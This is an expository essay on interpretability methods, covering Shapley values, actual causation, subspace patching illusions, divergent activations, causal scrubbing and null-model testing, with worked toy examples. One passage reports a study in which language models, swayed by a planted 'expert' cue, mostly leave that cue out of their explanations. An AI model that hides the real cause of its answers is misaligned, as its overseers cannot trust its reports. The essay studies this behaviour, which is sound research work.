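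This score uses the 2001 definition, which allows other components to change. In the OR network, b has to change before y depends on a, so each input scores 1/2. In the AND network, y already depends on each input, so each scores 1. In the preemption network, p scores 1, because freezing q at its actual value does not count as a change.

Chockler and Halpern point out that this last kind of comparison may be unreasonable. In the story of the rocks, it requires Billy to throw and miss, although his throws are supposed to be perfectly accurate. If we rule that out, we have to stop Billy from throwing instead, which lowers Suzy's responsibility to 1/2. The same worry applies to ablation.

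Responsibility also ignores how many combinations a component belongs to. Suppose a, b and c are all active, and y is 1 if c is active or if both a and b are. We can make y depend on any one of them by switching off one of the others, so each scores 1/2, even though c can make y equal 1 alone and a and b can only do so together. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism and proposes Shapley values, which take every responsible group into account.

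### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a network with n components, let v(S) be the output when the components in the group S keep their normal values and all others have replacement values. The Shapley value of component i is

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that does not contain i. This is the same as restoring the components one at a time in a random order and averaging how much the output rises when i is restored. For the two small networks, with 0 as the replacement value, there are two possible orders.

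| Order | OR: rise from a | OR: rise from b | AND: rise from a | AND: rise from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, then a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each input of the OR network now scores 1/2 instead of 0, but the inputs of the AND network also score 1/2, so the scores no longer distinguish OR from AND. Any method will give this result if it gives interchangeable components equal scores and makes the scores add up to the change in the output, because that change is 1 in both networks.

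In the table, the rise when a component is restored first is its denoising score, and the rise when it is restored last is its noising score. When there are two components, the Shapley value of each is the average of its two scores. Sorting connections into gates requires both scores, which can't be recovered from the average alone.

In the example with a, b and c, the Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so c gets more credit. But redundancy still dilutes the scores. If each of ten components is enough alone to produce an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, so a researcher who keeps only components above 0.15 would discard all ten.

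Other researchers think redundant parts should score 0. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) scores each segment of a prompt by how much information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. Two exact duplicates both get 0, which Sengupta and colleagues consider desirable because repeating an instruction should not make it more important. In their example, someone asks the way to a café and hears the same directions from two people. They think the first person should get most of the credit and the second almost none. But if the answers are exact duplicates, their formula gives neither person any credit, which is the same false negative that ablation produces in the OR network.

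### Backups and the cost of Shapley values

In the preemption network, the Shapley values depend on which value a component takes when it is restored. If q always returns to its normal value of 0, then p scores 1 and q scores 0. If q instead responds to the current value of p, restoring q while p is 0 raises y to 1. The two components then score 1/2 each, although q was inactive in the actual run. Both conventions are defensible, but only the first describes what produced the output.

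Exact Shapley values require v(S) for every group, which is impractical for all the attention heads of a language model. Researchers therefore sample random orders. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, one order takes 145 runs of the model per prompt, so 100 orders take 14,500. If a head raises the output by 1 in half of the orders and doesn't change it in the rest, the standard error of its estimated Shapley value after 100 orders is 0.05.

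*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used Shapley values to score the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image. To reduce the computation needed, Ghorbani and Zou treated the search for the most important filters as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm decides where further samples are most useful. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters effectively destroyed the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images. This shows that the scores identified a group that mattered, but not whether the filters in it were backups for each other or all had to work together.

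### Keeping OR and AND apart

One way to recover the lost distinction is to report an interaction term alongside the Shapley values. For two components, it is

v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅).

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR network and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND network. It would be 0 if y were a + b. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates that the components need each other. The Shapley value gives each component its effect alone plus half the interaction, which is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the OR network and 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 in the AND network.

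With more than two components, researchers can average a pair's interaction over groups of the others. If any one of three components is enough on its own, the interaction between two of them is −1 when the third is inactive and 0 when it is active. With Shapley weighting, the average is −1/2, which reveals redundancy that researchers would miss by removing pairs from the intact network. But the averaging takes more computation, since researchers have to repeat it for every pair.

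Another approach is to score necessity and sufficiency separately. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines the sufficiency of a = 1 for y = 1 as the probability that y is 1 given that a is 1, and its necessity as the probability that a is 1 given that y is 1. If the four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the scores are as follows.

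| Measure | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of a = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Necessity of a = 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient sets | {a} and {b} | {a, b} |
| Halpern–Pearl causes | {a, b} | {a} and {b} |

These definitions use observed frequencies, so an input that merely accompanies the real cause could also score highly. Watson and colleagues allow for causal versions in which the researcher sets the values. Judea Pearl's probability of necessity, for example, is the probability that y would have been different without the cause, given that the cause and y both occurred. For a = b = 1, this is 0 in the OR network and 1 in the AND network.

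Watson and colleagues also prove that a Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature increases the sufficiency of a random group. They argue for reporting the smallest groups that pass a chosen threshold of sufficiency instead, because the average includes many irrelevant groups. The last two rows of the table show that these smallest sufficient sets mirror Halpern–Pearl causes, since the values in a sufficient set keep the output as it is, while those in a cause have to change to alter it.

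### Do Shapley values credit the wrong features?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise a more serious objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They prove that a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction can have a non-zero Shapley value, and a relevant one can have a value of zero. Both can happen in the same prediction. Their results concern input features, but the same arithmetic applies to internal components that have two possible values.

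*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines relevance using sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Such a set is irreducible if removing any feature would end the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise.

The AND network shows the first kind of failure. Let a = 0 and b = 1, so y = 0. The value of a guarantees this output, so a is relevant and b is irrelevant. Suppose replacement values are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The expected output is then 1/4 when we know neither input, 1/2 when we know only b, and 0 whenever we know a. The Shapley value of b is the average of 1/2 − 1/4 and 0 − 0, which is 1/8, although b is irrelevant.

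The second kind of failure needs a third input. Let y equal b when b and c agree. When b = 1 and c = 0, let y equal a, and when b = 0 and c = 1, let y equal 1 − a. Suppose a = b = c = 1, so that y = 1. The values of a and b together guarantee this output, and neither does so alone, so a is relevant. But its Shapley value is 0:

| Inputs already known | Expected y without a | Expected y with a | Change |
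|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 |
| c | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| b and c | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The positive and negative changes have the same weight and cancel. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* concludes that Shapley values are not guaranteed to correlate with relevance.

One reply is that standards other than relevance are also reasonable. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) requires a variable to score 0 only if changing it could not change the outcome under any setting of the other variables. In the AND network, changing b changes y when a is 1, so this standard allows b a score of 1/8. That score would still mislead someone who wants to know what determined the output in the actual run.

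We can also attribute the problem to v(S) rather than to Shapley's formula. We can define v(S) as 1 if the values in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the AND example, a then scores 1 and b scores 0. In the example with three inputs, a and c score 1/6 each and b scores 2/3. This version gives a positive score to exactly the relevant features, because a feature can complete a guarantee only if it belongs to an irreducible set. However, it is very difficult to check whether a few values guarantee a large network's output.

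Proofs that these two kinds of failure exist don't show how often they occur in trained networks. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* extends the result on incorrect rankings to Boolean functions with any number of variables, but leaves open which functions produce them.

### The choice of baseline

Shapley values also depend on the replacement values, or baseline. In the AND network with a = 0 and b = 1, each of three baselines gives different Shapley values.

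| Replacement value for both inputs | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row agrees with relevance, but no single baseline does so for every input. Watson and colleagues attribute much of the variety in Shapley methods to the choice of baseline. Some methods draw replacement values for the unknown features from those features' overall distribution, others from their distribution given the known features, and others from their distribution after an intervention on the known features.

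Lee and colleagues prefer to draw the baseline from normal cases, because people tend to cite abnormal causes. A forest fire needs both oxygen and lightning, but people usually blame the lightning. Suppose that a (oxygen) and b (lightning) in the AND network are independent, and that a is 1 in 90% of cases and b is 1 in 10%. When both are 1, the Shapley values are 0.055 for a and 0.855 for b. With a baseline of 0, they were 1/2 each.

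This suits explaining a surprising event, but may not suit explaining a mechanism. The AND network treats its two inputs identically, so the difference between 0.055 and 0.855 comes entirely from how often each input is 1 in the data. A researcher who compared these scores without knowing the baseline might think the network relies mainly on b.

### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attribution methods with two common properties can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as inferring how the output responds to small changes in a feature. The first property is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in the output from a baseline. The second is linearity, which means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. The result applies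 to every method with both properties, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, and holds for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks.

Two functions of a single input show why completeness is a problem:

- f = x
- g = 3x − 4 × ReLU(x − 1)

Both f and g are 0 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 2. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires a score of 2 for x in both functions. But raising x from 2 to 3 raises f to 3 and lowers g to 1. The score correctly describes the total change from the baseline but doesn't show how either function changes near x = 2.

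Shapley values can still be informative despite the theorem. In the example, someone who wants to know the total change gets the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the task first and then testing the model directly on it, which often works better than using a general-purpose score. Here that means running each function once more, at x = 3. A researcher who wants to disable a behaviour would remove the proposed components together and check whether the behaviour stops.

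### Computing actual causes in practice

Actual causation avoids some of these problems because it does not average, but it requires a search. Each variable can be part of the proposed cause, frozen at its actual value, or left to respond normally, so n variables allow up to 3ⁿ combinations. For 28 variables, that is about 2.3 × 10¹³.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives an algorithm that searches these combinations without testing each one. For a proposed cause, the algorithm starts with all the choices of which other variables to freeze and calculates limits within which the network's output must lie. If every output within the limits preserves the prediction, it discards the group of choices. If every output changes the prediction, it has found a cause. Otherwise it splits the group according to whether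 one more variable is frozen, and repeats the calculation.

In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more counts as high risk. Changing "high expenses" lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Changing "negative cashflow" reverses the decision only if the algorithm freezes a third variable, unsecured exposure, at its actual value. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, negative cashflow is therefore also a cause.

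The algorithm finds every minimal cause, and it finished every test run with up to 28 yes-or-no variables within 180 seconds. Testing combinations one by one worked only up to 20 variables, where it took a median of 92.0 seconds, compared with 5.8 for the algorithm. Among the completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so reporting only one would often be incomplete. In tests with 10 variables, Strobel and colleagues used networks with between 96 and 8,160 hidden ReLUs and found that network size had little effect on running time.

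In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) replace the search with sampling. They imagine a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without checking it. Changing her gender alone would not help, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her for it. But if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan, so her gender is the cause. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, tends to split the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit.

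The Halpern–Pearl definition requires only one set of frozen variables that reveals the dependence, but Urbaniak and colleagues average over many sets to get a graded score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the variable is an actual cause. The score also agreed with actual causation in all ten of their checks on simple cases, including overdetermination and preemption. However, sampling may miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal, or the other sets may bring the average close to 0.

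Neither study scores the internal components of a trained predictor. The possible causes are variables such as income or gender, and Strobel and colleagues treat the network as a fixed function whose hidden units are not candidates. In principle, the Halpern–Pearl definition applies to hidden units too, since a network is a system of equations. But the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small allow about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations, and the heads' values are not limited to yes or no. Strobel and colleagues note that with continuous variables, finding every minimal cause is no longer a finite search.

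Both theories would be practical with a shorter list of candidates. For example, the IOI circuit has three name movers and eight backup heads. With one replacement value for each of these 11 heads, there are 177,147 combinations to consider for actual causation and 2,048 groups for exact Shapley values.

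## When do interventions credit a part that does not do the work?

Setting component r to 7 in the first toy network gives r a score of 7, although r is 0 in every normal run. Researchers can avoid this error by using only values that the component takes on real inputs, which would keep r at 0. This precaution may not work when they patch a direction in the space of a component's values instead of the whole component.

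### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem using a network that copies its input. The input x produces three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. They call h₁ disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, and h₂ dormant because it is 0 on every input but would change the output if it took another value. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

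To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher first calculates the projection p of each run's values onto v, which measures how far they extend in that direction. The researcher then moves the values of the normal run along v until their projection matches that of the second run, p′:

new h = h + (p′ − p)v.

Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and patch from a run with x = −1 into a run with x = 1.

1. In the normal run, h = (1, 0, 1) and p = 1/√2.
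2. In the second run, h = (−1, 0, −1) and p′ = −1/√2.
3. The difference p′ − p is −√2, so the researcher adds −√2 × v = (−1, −1, 0).
4. The new values are (0, −1, 1), and y = 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

The output changes from 1 to −1, as it would if v carried the input. But v combines two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that contribute nothing to the output in normal runs. The difference between the runs comes from h₁, and the patch spreads it equally over h₁ and h₂. The output does not depend on h₁, so only the change in h₂ affects it.

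| What the researcher patches | New h | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Patching h₁ and h₂ together does not change y, but patching along a single direction that combines them does. Patching along the two diagonal directions in the table changes y by −2 and +2, and these effects cancel when the researcher patches both.

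### The same effect in language models

Researchers often find directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. DAS will therefore find a direction like (1, 1, 0)/√2 if patching along it produces the predicted outputs.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using pairs of sentences that differed only in which of the two names came first. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers use it to find the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but does not contribute significantly to the circuit. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the activations of this block's neurons and another in the residual stream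 just after the block. They tested both directions on new names and sentence templates.

They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. A 100% reduction makes the two logits equal, and a larger reduction makes the repeated name's logit higher.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the repeated name |
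|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

An MLP block's neurons affect the rest of the model only through its second matrix, which here turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' values have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that lay in these dimensions, the direction lost most of its effect. Patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

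They also repeated the search in an MLP block with random weights, adding the change in that block's output to the real block's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. This is good evidence that the original direction's success depended more on the block's position in the network than on what the block had learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. The earlier component's signal reaches the block's neurons, and some of it varies along dimensions that the block's second weight matrix maps to zero. The neurons also have directions that could produce the same effect as the signal if they were activated. A patch can combine these two kinds of direction, whether or not the block normally takes part in the task.

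The same thing happened with factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model. Patching along a direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, but patching the whole block barely changed its preference between the two cities. Removing the direction's disconnected part also removed the effect. In layers 20 to 35, a popular method for editing facts, ROME, changes an MLP block's weights in a way that closely resembles such a patch. This may explain an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it. The edit is still useful for changing the answer, but its success does not show where the model stores the fact.

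### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that normal activity usually varies partly in dimensions that later weights do not pass on, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

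Wu and colleagues use h₃ in the toy network as an example. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the second has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. When they patch from x = 5 into x = 1, patching h₃ gives 5, but patching with only (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives 1.8. The check would therefore reject h₃, even though x affects the output only through h₃.

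But this result depends on not rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original code does rescale. They claim that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but in this example it removes the loss:

| Direction | Full patch | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
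| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, h₃ looks more suspicious on the check than the dormant pathway does. With rescaling, both directions pass, because a network with one output has only one connected direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5. The check is therefore useless in this network, although it can distinguish directions in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues also point out that we can view the toy network as calculating x − x + x. If we describe h using the two diagonal directions and h₃, they contribute x, −x and x to the output. On this view, (1, 1, 0)/√2 does carry the input, and the other diagonal cancels it, much as b cancels a in the erasure network. Measuring contributions would not settle the dispute, because the result also depends on which directions we use.

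Makelov and colleagues accept that, for this reason, the labels in the toy network are artificial. They still think cancelling signals are an unlikely explanation in GPT-2. The directions appear even with random weights, and it would be surprising if every MLP block between two communicating heads contained strong signals that cancelled almost exactly. Changing coordinates as freely as in the toy network would also mean mixing an MLP block's neurons with the residual stream, and they argue that these parts have different functions.

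The two groups also disagree about how strong the GPT-2 evidence is. Wu and colleagues argue that because the model gets about 92% of the answers right, finding a direction that changes 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing relevant. They add that a fall in logit difference can look large when little has changed. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the logit difference halves. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several heads usually share a signal, so one part that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The model's average logit difference was about 3.5, so Wu and colleagues' example uses a much smaller preference than was typical in this experiment.

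The criticism of the factual recall experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction only has to make the model return the second prompt's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

In their own experiments on the IOI task, Wu and colleagues found that directions in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases, while directions in the MLP block did so in only 4%. Both groups therefore agree on where the position signal is easiest to find. They disagree about whether a direction that works by activating a dormant pathway reveals something about the network's structure or misleads the researcher. Such a direction does show what the network could do, but it is weak evidence that the trained block carries the signal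 in normal runs, because a random block gives the same result.

### Values that never occur in normal runs

No input to the toy network produces the patched values (0, −1, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such values divergent and show that common interventions produce them. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

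Values from normal runs can still form a divergent combination, as in spoofing. Suppose the normal values of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If a researcher takes the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that avoid this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the neurons' axes.

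Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One method adds the difference between two groups' average values, another replaces the values with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is a version of DAS. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points in one cloud have to move to form another. For all three methods, patched values were farther from normal values than two sets of normal values were from each other. They caution that this divergence does not make the methods invalid.

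Even the correct patch in the toy network is divergent, because patching h₃ gives (1, 0, −1), while h₁ and h₃ are always equal in normal runs. This divergence is harmless if we want to know how the output depends on h₃, because nothing uses h₁. More generally, Grant and colleagues consider a divergence harmless to many claims if adding it to any normal value does not change the result of the later computation. But whether it is harmless depends on the claim, since a change that does not affect the output may still affect the steps in between.

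A divergence is harmful if it produces the expected output through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that calculates

s = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and assigns an input to class A if s is above 0. There are two normal inputs in each class. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the inputs in class B should move them to class A.

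| Input | h | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Third ReLU | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

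Both patches succeed, but the first works only through the third ReLU, which is 0 on every normal input. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would wrongly conclude that the network normally uses this mechanism.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched values to the nearest point between the normal values of class A. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where s is 0, so the patches no longer work. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. However, this point is the average of the two normal inputs in class A, and the network does not assign that average to class A. The failure may therefore show only that values between two normal ones need not behave normally, so this safeguard is less reliable than it seems.

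A divergence can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a class C to the network, along with a context value that favours it. In normal runs, the network chooses C only if this value is above 1.25. With the first patch in the table applied, a value of 0.75 is enough. Someone who tested the patch only at 0.5 would see the expected answer, A, and miss the change. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting any divergence that could affect later computation.

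### Training patches to stay close to normal values

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence by adding a second term to the quantity that DAS minimises:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance from normal values.

The DAS loss measures how far the outputs are from the predicted ones. A second term, weighted by ε, penalises patched values that are far from an average of normal values or point in a different direction from it. The researcher takes this average over runs in which the hypothesis's variables have the values that the patch is meant to produce.

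In the toy network, a patch from x = −1 should produce the hidden activations (−1, 0, −1). Patching the dormant pathway gives (0, −1, 1), which is a squared distance of 6 from that target, and patching h₃ gives (1, 0, −1), which is a squared distance of 4. Patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 gives exactly (−1, 0, −1). All three patches produce the right output, so the DAS loss alone does not distinguish between them, but the added term would favour the last.

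In the language model that Grant and colleagues used for the DAS experiment, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. They also tested a small classifier with ten classes and artificial data, where they replaced the DAS loss with a modified loss that applies only to the directions that matter for the hypothesis. Divergence along the two relevant features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the share of patches that gave the predicted answer was above 99% with both losses.

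Patches trained with the modified loss also worked better on classes that Grant and colleagues had held out. Across 30 runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on these classes, and runs with more divergence tended to have lower accuracy. This suggests that the new loss does more than make patched values look normal, but the evidence comes from a simple artificial task. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence does not rule out an active hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to separate harmful from harmless cases.

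### When gains and losses cancel

Averaging an intervention's effects over many inputs can also support a false explanation. In causal scrubbing, some swaps may improve the model's answers while others make them worse, so the average loss can stay the same even if the hypothesis is wrong. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives two examples.

Suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model adds the numbers correctly but then adds 2 to the sum, so its error is always 2. To test the false hypothesis that the model ignores the last entry, causal scrubbing replaces this entry with the last entry of a random list.

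| Last entry | Replacement | Share of cases | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2. With random labels it would be 6, so the share of loss recovered is (2 − 6)/(2 − 6) = 100%. The hypothesis passes even though the swap changes the model's output in half the cases.

In the essay's other example, the inputs are two bits, and the correct answer is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. The model always returns the first bit, while the hypothesis claims that it returns the second. The average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing. Random labels also give an error of 0.5, so the share of loss recovered is 0/0, which is undefined. A researcher should notice here that the model does no better than random labels, but would have no such warning in the sum example.

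This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes. If its loss were 0 on every input, a swap could not lower it. The essay recommends looking at the loss on each input, not only the average. The choice of loss can matter too. With squared error, scrubbing would raise the model's loss in the sum example from 4 to 6, which would reveal the mistake.

The method did much better when the model was perfect. For the program that adds four digits, the essay reports tests of all 24 possible orders, and the loss was higher for hypotheses that got more of the additions wrong. Both false acceptances come from artificial programs, and the essay includes no claim about how often they occur in trained networks.

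### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 unrelated regions at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will appear significant by chance.

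Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights and averaged each layer's values over the words in each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether a review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

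The probe's success may be more than chance. Random weights mix up the information about a sentence's words but need not destroy it, so a probe can learn which patterns go with positive words. But concluding that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, or that it used this information to produce an output, would be a false positive.

Méloux and colleagues collect similar results for other methods. Some maps of important pixels still look plausible after researchers randomise an image classifier's weights, and sparse autoencoders can find apparently interpretable features in random transformers. Searches that use interventions have also produced explanations of random networks, whether they looked for circuits or for parts that behave like the variables in a simple causal model.

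Some of these explanations could be correct, since a random network still calculates its output somehow, and ablating one of its components can have a real effect. But if a method gives equally good explanations for trained and random networks, its success on a trained network does not show that training created the mechanism. According to Méloux and colleagues, many of these failures occur because incompatible explanations often fit the same data.

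### Comparing scores with a null model

A null model shows what scores a method would give if the claim were false. Méloux and colleagues recommend starting with networks with the same design but random weights. Suppose a circuit in a trained network scores 0.8, and the same search is applied to 99 random networks and in four of them finds a circuit that scores at least 0.8. Counting the trained network, 5 out of 100 networks reach this score, so the p-value is 0.05. For probes, Méloux and colleagues found that testing against random networks removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the remaining effects.

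They consider this a very weak test, since a trained network differs from a random one in many ways. Beating the null model shows that training made a difference, but not that the proposed component produces the behavior.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier studies. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into the models, matched the ideal properties, while circuits discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The synthetic results are reassuring about the tests because the correct circuits were known. A poor result for a discovered circuit could mean either that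 the circuit is wrong or that the behaviour has no small, self-contained circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report uncertainty. If a component's scores on 100 prompts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.2 and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. But this interval only accounts for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues propose treating the whole explanation as an estimate and testing it against other explanations of the same computation. If several fit equally well, the reported uncertainty should be large, even if the researcher used many prompts.

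A null model can also target the particular variable in a claim. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether language models reuse the real cause of an answer when they later explain it. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. But their explanations rarely mentioned the cue, so Eftekharizadeh looked for its influence inside the models.

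In the most promising case, a direction in the model's values predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). In all three repetitions, intervening on this direction had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction matched to the general spread of the model's values. Eftekharizadeh then ran a further check that many studies might have skipped, fitting another direction in the same way after scrambling the cue labels, so that it could not represent the actual cue. Intervening on this second direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

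Subtracting the effect of the scrambled direction leaves only 24% to 39% of the original effect. Eftekharizadeh concluded that the experiment had not shown that the explanation depended on the cue. The random direction was too weak a comparison because it had not gone through the same fitting procedure. The model may still have used the cue through a pathway that the experiment did not test.

A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the interventions being compared had changed its values by different amounts. This can happen even when two directions have the same length. In the patching formula, the size of the change is |p′ − p|, which depends on how much the two runs differ along the direction. Patching from x = −1 into x = 1 in the toy network changes h by √2 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, but by 2√2 along (1, 0, 1)/√2. Eftekharizadeh recommends reporting the size of each change alongside its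 effect, because a larger effect may simply come from a larger change.

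## How accurate are gradient estimates, and how have they been repaired?

Activation patching takes one extra run of the network for every component and every prompt. In the language model Chinchilla 70B, a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron values, and patching them one at a time at 100 runs per second would take over 300 days (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP\**). Connections are also numerous, with 32,491 between the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

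### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all of these scores at once. It assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as a component moves from its normal value a to its replacement value a′:

score ≈ (a − a′) × ∂y/∂a.

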